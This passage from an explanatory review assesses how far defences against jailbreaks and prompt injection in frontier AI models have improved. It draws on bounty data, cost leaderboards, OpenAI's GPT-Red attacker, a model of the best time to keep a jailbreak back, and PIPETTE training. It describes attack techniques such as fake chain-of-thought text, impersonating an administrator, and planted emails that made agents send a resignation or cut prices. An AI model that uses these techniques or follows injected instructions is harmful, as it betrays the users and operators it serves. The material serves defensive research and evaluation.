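The attackers could adapt to each system, so the fall in successes per attempt is evidence that the tail shrank. But the newest system had only one success, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 28 per million, which is above the rate measured for the oldest. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, with 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in 20. The filters also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments along the way.

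The savings in computing are much clearer than the gain in security. The refusal rate also fell, though by less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 chemical-weapons filters, but the older system in their table had a rate of only 0.073%.

Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe backed up by a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their probes check only the prompt, while Anthropic's also check the answer as it is generated. Cyberattacks are also harder to filter, because a request to find a flaw in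 a program may come from someone who wants to fix it.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

In the bounties for the oldest system in the table, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Someone found one for the next system after 100 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage version or the newest system, but participants did find high-risk jailbreaks, which took an average of 33 hours for the two-stage version and 30 hours for the newest.

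These times don't show steady progress, but they are also a poor measure of difficulty because they leave out everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the newest system and found one high-risk jailbreak. The 30 hours is a guide to how long a skilled and lucky attacker needs. A developer estimating the cost of hiring people until one succeeds would do better to use the 1,736 hours, though that figure is very rough because it rests on a single success.

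A universal jailbreak may also exist even if nobody wins the bounty. Experts working outside the bounty found some for the two-stage system, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI have tested versions of Anthropic's filters, and professional teams like these can use methods that few bounty hunters have.

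*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates the cost of finding jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested four models with combinations of more than 60 publicly known techniques. It ran 1,500 attacks on each model and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
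|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | over $14,200 |

A developer can evidently make known techniques far more expensive to use. The last two prices are lower limits for this particular search, though, and an attacker with a new idea might pay much less. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" and points out that an attacker stopped by one company can go to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

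Single successes are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's protections. In November 2026, it listed rates on chemical weapons requests of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be compared with the 5.1 per million in Anthropic's bounty, because the bounty counted only jailbreaks that worked on most of the questions.

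### Automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested recent Claude models on a much wider range of harmful requests (Franco, 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*). The 7,826 requests ranged from insults and copyright to malware and child safety. The first round covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later one added Fable 5.1. An open model with its safety training removed wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

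| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes or set role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One prompt rewritten after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | not tested |
| Search that branches from the best prompts so far | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed attacks made Opus 4.8 look far more robust than it was, as in the re-tests of published defences. About one in 600 succeeded, compared with one in 12 for the branching search.

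Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker with the same settings, so their results are comparable. The success rate was 79% lower on Fable 5 for fixed disguises and 86% lower for persuasion, but only 41% lower for the adaptive branching search. Testing only the simpler attacks would therefore have overstated the improvement against an adaptive attacker by about a factor of two. The study can't separate the effect of filters from the effect of training the model itself.

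Among prompts that the models answered, the search succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, so Franco concludes that the two differ mainly in how often they decline to reply. That difference is still real, because a filter protects by declining to reply.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. It was tested with a newer attacker model, so part of the rise may reflect better attacks. Successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of rewriting, but the branching search was only three levels deep, so the study provides little evidence about an attacker who makes hundreds of tries.

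### Jailbreaks that attackers keep back

All these tests count only attacks that someone was willing to reveal, and developers keep some of what they learn private. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic runs a closed programme for jailbreaks about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It lets anyone submit a Fable 5 jailbreak for cyberattacks without signing a secrecy agreement, but does not pay for these submissions.

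Attackers have their own reason for secrecy. A jailbreak may stop working once someone uses it and the developer notices, and the next model will probably be more useful to misuse. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this into a small model. Suppose that an unused jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of D months is 2^(−D/h). Suppose also that its value grows by one unit each time the abilities of AI models double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting is then

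U(D) = 2^(−D/h) · (1 + D/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

D = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

An attacker should therefore wait whenever h is more than about 0.69 times τ. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The next table applies the formulas to four half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
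|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted for years, and jailbreaks that durable would be well worth saving. The essay reports no comparable survival data for secret jailbreaks, and it describes stockpiling by well-funded groups only as reasonably likely. The model also assumes that attackers must choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later. But a careful attacker might use one occasionally at little risk, and a criminal who needs money this month may not want to wait a year. The assumption that value grows steadily with ability could be wrong in either direction.

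Retraining a filter on observed attacks, as Piet and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily shorten the time that an unused jailbreak keeps working. It may work until someone else finds the same weakness or the developer makes a change broad enough to remove it by accident. Bounties can make it more likely that someone else finds the weakness, because they pay people to search. They also give the original finder a reason to sell the jailbreak to the developer now, though a $15,000 bounty is little compared with what a government or a criminal group might pay.

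### Rating how much a jailbreak matters

A 2026 dispute over one jailbreak showed that counting successful attacks can miss how severe they are. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found that Fable 5 would look for security flaws if the user presented the task as ordinary code repair. The US government restricted exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks. Less capable models, including one that anyone could download, could find the same flaws, so Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor. When Anthropic brought the model back, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

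In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as useful as a model with no safeguards |
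| Capability scope | Works for one specific task or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it throughout | A beginner can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two scores measure likelihood. Together, the four scores give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. If Techzine's account is right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score high for ease of discovery but at or near zero for capability gain, so it should get a low rating.

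Scoring jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker can change which of two filters looks better. Suppose one filter lets through 50 jailbreaks that give no more help than existing tools, and another lets through a single jailbreak that gives beginners an automated hacking system. The second filter is more dangerous despite having fewer failures. Scoring scope and ease of deployment also distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a trick that worked once for an expert.

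The scale is harder to use for measuring progress because its baseline, what freely available models can do, changes over time. A jailbreak that gets a 3 for capability gain in 2026 might get a 0 in 2028 if freely available models can do the same. Fewer critical jailbreaks could therefore mean that filters had improved or only that freely available models had become more capable. To compare filters over time, a tester would have to keep the baseline fixed or report how many ratings changed because the baseline did.

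The Forum has not finished the scale. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that it invited comments until 21 December 2026, and Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. The Forum could revisit the score of zero for ease of discovery that it gives to jailbreaks that take substantial resources to find. That score makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since few other people will find them. But an attacker who has already found one and is saving it for a better model no longer needs those resources.

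## GPT-Red and training against an attacker that also learns

The Go experiments did not show what a large laboratory could achieve by training a language model against an attacker that keeps learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this. To build the attacker, also called GPT-Red, the company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by trial and error to attack OpenAI's other models, mainly by prompt injection. This took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its commercial models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the flagship.

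### What each side controls

OpenAI built most of the practice scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and fixing code. GPT-Red can change only one part of each scenario, such as the body of an email, a search result, part of a web page or a few unimportant files, and it can't change the user's instructions. It usually gets the user's latest message and the text its attack will replace. It also gets a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address or deleting a folder.

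A round of training works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and studies the result. It can often see everything the defender did and how likely the defender was to choose each word.
3. GPT-Red revises the attack and tries again, up to a limit, then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
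5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. Both models learn from the outcome.

The rewards depend on the kind of attack. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly than this report has so far. Its definition also covers direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN.

| Kind of attack | What GPT-Red writes | GPT-Red earns a reward if | The defender earns a reward if |
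|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Text or an image in material the defender reads | The defender carries out GPT-Red's goal | It ignores the attack and finishes the user's task |
| Direct injection | A message in the conversation | The defender breaks a higher-ranking instruction | It keeps to that instruction |
| Jailbreak | One or more user messages | The answer is close to the most harmful one possible | It refuses or answers safely |

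The defender has to finish the user's task because it could otherwise earn full marks by stopping whenever it saw anything odd.

### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against a group of models that resist different attacks, so that it had to look for each one's weakness. To check that this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had adapted them to their targets.

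Letting the defenders learn also helped. An attacker trained against a fixed defender got better at beating that defender but did worse against others. In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks first, and one that kept learning. The defender trained against the attacker that kept learning was the most robust on held-out tests.

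In these smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Some of the more complex strategies appeared only late in training. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily throughout, although over a short period the tail looks as if it is shifting rather than shrinking.

### How the attacks reached GPT-5.6

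GPT-Red practised against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. Once it had finished learning, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections and mixed them with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a strong attacker that had not practised against it. OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several earlier models, though not for GPT-5.1.

The company ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, it held out of training one set of tasks from each area of use and everything that involved coding agents. Across these tests, between 11% and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6, although Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous tasks can keep any model from a perfect score.

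These tests used stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but the attack strategies weren't necessarily new. OpenAI divided the attacks by strength and by task, so GPT-5.6 may have trained on weaker examples of the same strategies. Testing it against new strategies would require leaving whole strategies out of training, as suggested earlier for *Rapid Response*.

### The contest behind the human comparison

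The comparison between GPT-Red and people uses scenarios from a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. Contestants had three weeks to compete for $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an AI agent received an ordinary request, such as checking for urgent emails, and the contestant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they were trying to make the agent take, such as marking an important email as read. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email and home controls, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved an agent that operated a computer through its screen.

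In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply hid this from the user. The organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models, and the organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models, including GPT-5.1.

OpenAI made its own copy of these scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Its blog post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

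The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which the contestants as a group beat GPT-5.1. The organisers' collection of successful attacks includes 109 on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so the contestants must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%, even though it joined only for the second of the two main rounds.

The 13% is more likely the average success rate of individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they took the contest's data, removed the human-written attack from each example and had the models write a new one. Many of the human attacks were probably aimed at other models, because the organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Such attacks may work poorly on other models. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the open models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

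GPT-Red also had the advantage of testing and revising its attacks on GPT-5.1 itself. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing, it did about as well as the human attacks, and it did much better when it could test its attacks. Some of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from repeated tries. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but this result doesn't show that it would beat skilled people who had as many tries at the same model. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

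### What the percentages count

OpenAI has published several success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6, and they measure different things. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, gives results for known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results for GPT-Red that OpenAI added in August. The next table combines both sets of results with figures from Wallace and colleagues.

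| Test | Success is a share of | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored "fake chain of thought" attacks | Stored attacks | 94.8% | 4.1% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | Stored attacks | 57.7% | 9.0% |
| Known attacks through connected services such as email | Stored attacks | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | All its queries to the model | – | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | All its queries to the model | – | 3.77% |

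A fake chain of thought is text that imitates a model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes it for its own. OpenAI says the success rate of this attack fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

This fits the 0.05% figure because the two figures cover different sets of attempts. The stored attacks came from a training run that specialised in strong examples of this one strategy. The 0.05% counts every query GPT-Red made in the direct scenarios, including first drafts and other strategies. Suppose it sent Sol 20,000 queries and 10 succeeded, which is 0.05%. If 200 of those queries used a fake chain of thought and 4% of them worked, they would account for eight of the ten successes. The grading may also have differed, since OpenAI used an updated set of direct scenarios with fewer ambiguous cases and fewer ways to fool the grader.

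Neither of GPT-Red's rates on GPT-5.6 can be compared with its 84% on GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which it succeeded when allowed many queries for each. A rate of 3.77% per query could correspond to very different shares of scenarios. With 20 independent tries per scenario, GPT-Red would succeed in about 54% of scenarios if all were equally hard (1 − 0.9623^20), but in only about 4% if its attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

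OpenAI also reports that Sol fails one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which it doesn't name. The failure rate could have dropped from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, so the ratio alone gives little information about how many attacks still work.

### The case that the tail shrank

The best evidence comes from running GPT-Red against successive OpenAI models in the contest scenarios, which differed from the scenarios GPT-Red trained on. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on each model. Its success rate per attempt fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onward, to less than 4% on GPT-5.6. This comes close to testing whether the tail is shrinking or shifting, because the same adaptive attacker faced each model under the same conditions.

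Unlike outsiders, GPT-Red often has access to the defender's full record of actions and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Few outsiders could afford to train an attacker on this scale. A model that resists GPT-Red should therefore resist most attackers who use similar methods with fewer resources.

The training also seems to cover the strategies people used in 2025. Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting one grading mistake, found that every one had failed. Those attacks were varied. Dziemian and colleagues had used language models to group the contest's attempts into nearly 1,000 clusters and then reduce these to 27 strategies. The strategies' success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, so a defence that stopped only the most successful one would have left many others that worked almost as well. Most attempts combined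 several strategies, which makes the rates look more alike than they are, but it's still hard to see how GPT-5.6 could have stopped every attack by learning to resist only one or two.

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more requests or losing some of its abilities, as the retrained KataGo did. OpenAI says it tested for both and found that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected.

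### Why a new attacker might do better

GPT-Red had trained against the models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, so it could already have learned the older models' weaknesses. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, the retrained KataGo did far better against an attacker it had practised against than against a new one.

The comparison with Go is inexact because GPT-Red can study GPT-5.6's responses and change its approach during an attack, which the old Go attackers couldn't do to the same extent. But GPT-Red had already learned from other models which approaches to try first. OpenAI could settle the question by training a new attacker against GPT-5.6, with as much computing as it used for GPT-Red, and measuring how often it succeeds. The company plans to keep training stronger attackers, so it may be able to report this.

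It's also hard to isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues report no version of it trained without those attacks. Their smaller experiment with three kinds of attacker supports the method, but it tested only direct injections on a smaller model.

OpenAI also reports that it kept finding new threats to existing models as it increased GPT-Red's training. Those models must already have had the weaknesses, and more training may reveal others. A low success rate for one version of the attacker is therefore not a reliable limit on what a stronger version could do. The tail may still be shrinking, since the company says that the same training made its models much more resistant to these threats.

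An attack can be new when GPT-Red finds it and still be one that people would have found themselves. OpenAI calls the fake chain of thought a novel class of attack, but contestants used it in 13,878 attempts in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. According to Wallace and colleagues, it was new when GPT-Red found it, and another research group found it at about the same time. If GPT-Red and outsiders tend to find the same attacks, training on the ones GPT-Red finds will protect against more of the ones outsiders use. The concern is the attacks that only outsiders would find, and testing with GPT-Red doesn't show how many there are.

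Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several messages, with the extra filters turned off, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The company considers this test preliminary, but the result gives no sign that resistance to injections carried over to jailbreaks. A jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker who wants someone else's private emails. A more natural next step would be to hide the instructions in an image, or in several documents that the agent reads one after another.

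### Outside tests

OpenAI produced the GPT-Red results with its own attacker, scenarios and graders, and TechRepublic points out that independent tests are still needed to tell how well the results apply elsewhere. The outside tests described earlier, FAR.AI's of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, covered jailbreaks, so they don't show whether a hidden instruction can divert these models from a user's task.

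OpenAI's reporting has also been uneven. It released an updated Sol for ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, but the accompanying report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives only one prompt-injection result, for known attacks through connected services. The new version resisted all of them, but GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model, had already resisted 99.8%, so the test is too easy to show whether the update kept the resistance gained from GPT-Red.

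Future rounds of the contest could give better evidence. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. OpenAI helped design the first set of scenarios, so the contest isn't fully independent, but outsiders write the attacks. If the organisers included GPT-5.1 alongside newer models and gave people the same number of tries at each, the results would show whether human attackers also find the newer models harder to beat.

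### Whether OpenAI expects to solve the problem

OpenAI had trained an earlier attacker against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to their boss instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version. Even so, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

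At a success rate of 0.05%, GPT-Red needs roughly 2,000 queries for each successful direct injection on Sol, compared with about 27 for each indirect one, where the rate is 3.77%. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of an agent could make 27 tries cheaply and without risk, though someone less skilled than GPT-Red would probably need more.

Such practice helped GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After testing messages on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator, an old phishing tactic. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

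Even if the model believed the message, ordinary software could have prevented this by checking who sent it before changing a price. TechRepublic recommends such checks on every action an agent takes, and human approval for payments and other actions that could do serious damage.

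## Whether more training attacks help if they repeat one strategy

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several models at once because an attacker with a single opponent tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how such repetition harms the defender. The researchers used two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Each program attacked an undefended AI agent on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. They then trained the agent on each collection and tested it with three kinds of attack that were not in its training.

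On Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. PISmith also supplied more training attacks, 7,132 to RL-Hammer's 4,282. Yet the agent trained on PISmith's attacks did worse. The most successful of the three test attacks hijacked it on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

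### How uncertain the comparison is

These percentages correspond to 19 and 11 of only 40 test tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this makes the figures a stress test on known weak spots. They don't show how often attacks would succeed on tasks in general.

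Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence for the difference of 20 percentage points depends on which tasks each agent failed. If the agent with 19 failures failed all 11 tasks that the other failed, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the agents failed entirely different tasks, chance would produce such a gap about 20% of the time. If the results had instead come from separate samples of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. None of these calculations accounts for random variation in training, which can produce somewhat different agents from the same data.

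He and colleagues repeated the comparison on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method. The first method uses trial and error, rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. The second uses imitation, training the agent to copy what it did when there was no injection.

| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
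|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, trial and error | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Without the first row, the totals are 22 and 24 out of 120. The Llama rows are also weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because the two collections were nearly the same size. On Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's was two-thirds larger, the result depended on the training method. The experiment therefore suggests that many more successful attacks need not give better protection, but it doesn't establish that they make protection worse.

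Imitation hurt performance on ordinary tasks more than trial and error did. The undefended Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks, but only 15% to 16% after imitation. An agent that does less is also harder to hijack, which may explain part of imitation's better result in the table.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

He and colleagues suspect that both programs kept reusing a few strategies. The usual way of training such an attacker gives it little reason to do anything else. It writes a group of attacks for the same task, and each earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the attacker according to

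A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the attack's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If 4 of 16 attacks work, each of the four gets A = 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. A working attack gets the same 1.73 whether it is the first of its kind or the thousandth.

A strategy that works only slightly more often can then crowd out the others. Suppose that one strategy works 62% of the time and another 52%, that both start with equal shares of the attempts, and that each round of training multiplies a strategy's share by its success rate. After 24 rounds, the ratio of their shares is (62/52)^24, or about 68 to 1, even though the weaker strategy still works more than half the time.

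Tava (2026), a Microsoft researcher, found something similar in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In three separate runs, Tava trained an attacker to write jailbreaks while the defending model also learned. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Meanwhile, the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, as measured by a program, fell by 37% to 39%. Part of that fall came from the attacks growing longer, and among attacks of similar length it was about 30%. Attacks with a hypothetical or fictional framing grew from 14% of the successes early in training to 63% at the end, although in one run they reached only about a third.

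In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava kept the defender fixed in one run and let it learn in another. After 12 updates to each attacker, the one facing the fixed defender had lost half its variety and the other had lost a tenth. After 24 updates, both had lost nearly half. The learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it, but there was only one run of each kind, so luck could explain much of the early difference.

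By the end, more than 80% of the attacks in both runs began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still worked about half the time, only 10 to 13 percentage points less often than those with the common opening. Tava also measured how many three-word sequences the attacks shared. They shared few from the start and this hardly changed, so anyone relying on that measure would have seen plenty of variety throughout.

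RL-Hammer and PISmith include measures to encourage variety, but these have the same weakness. RL-Hammer can reward its attacker model for attacks that differ in wording or overall meaning, but the model earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks succeed often enough.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in several fields, where models trained for reward settle on a few of many equally good solutions. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) applies one alternative to red-teaming: it trains the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Two attacks that work equally well should then appear equally often.

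### Rewarding attacks that known components can't explain

He and colleagues instead changed the reward. Their system, PIPETTE, describes each attack as a combination of components, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, or presenting the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own workflow. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without the details of the task, how the attack diverts the agent.
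2. A second program converts each explanation into a list of numbers, x, so that similar explanations get similar numbers.
3. The system looks for a dictionary, D, of 32 components from which it can rebuild every explanation approximately as a weighted sum, Dγ. It chooses D and the weights γ to make ½‖x − Dγ‖² + α‖γ‖₁ as small as possible over all the explanations. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second, which adds up the sizes of the weights, favours using few components.
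4. For each new attack, the system picks out the closest components, and another language model judges how fully they explain it. The result is a score, E, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
5. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 − E. A failed attack earns no extra reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense.
6. Every 25 rounds, the system rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old explanations and adding those of new attacks that scored below 0.5.

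A working attack earns an extra 0.1 if known components explain it almost completely (E = 0.9), and an extra 0.8 if its strategy is mostly unfamiliar (E = 0.2). If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and keep earning the extra 0.8 by repeating it. The rebuild adds that strategy to the dictionary, so repeating it then earns almost nothing extra.

The second half of the system trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. The agent earns rewards for making these checks and for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. Training also scores each word the agent writes, by comparing how likely the agent would be to write it if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Training then reinforces the words that are more likely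 in the first case. When the agent stops halfway through a task, these scores give more information about its mistake than a single score for the whole attempt would.

### What the varied attacks achieved

To test the attacks separately from the new training method, He and colleagues used PIPETTE's collection with the two ordinary methods. The worst test attack hijacked 8, 1, 4 and 2 of the 40 tasks, in the order of the table's rows. The total is 15 out of 160, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith.

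This is the best evidence in the study that a better collection of attacks protects more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, at 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama. In each round, PIPETTE tried 12 practice tasks with 6 attacks each, while the other programs tried 4 tasks with 16 or 32 attacks each. Over 250 rounds, PIPETTE drew a task 3,000 times and each of the others drew one 1,000 times, so the agent may have benefited from seeing injections in more situations. A cleaner experiment would take equal numbers of attacks on the same tasks from each collection and vary only the number of strategies.

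The complete system did well against both fixed attacks and adaptive attackers, which could revise their injections about 250 times per task. The next table gives attack success rates before and after training. The fixed-attack results average five attacks on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the adaptive results use the 40 weak pairs.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Tree search, up to 250 tries | Genetic search, up to 248 tries | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
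|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | – | – | 60 → 63 |
| Llama 8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 39 → 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 40% → 2.5% | 70% → 5% | 91 → 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 50% → 5% | 92.5% → 10% | 49 → 48 |

Training changed the results on ordinary work by at most three tasks in either direction, which could easily be chance. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task less often after training. Its completion rate in the adaptive tests fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

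PIPETTE shrank the tail when tested with a fixed budget and an adaptive attacker. The result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the most informative because the genetic search succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks before training and only 4 after. With so few tasks, the true rate after training could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, still far below the rate before training. The study also tested SecOPD on agents against an adaptive attacker, a test SecOPD had lacked. On Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search succeeded on 30% of tasks against SecOPD, compared with 70% against the undefended model and 5% against PIPETTE.

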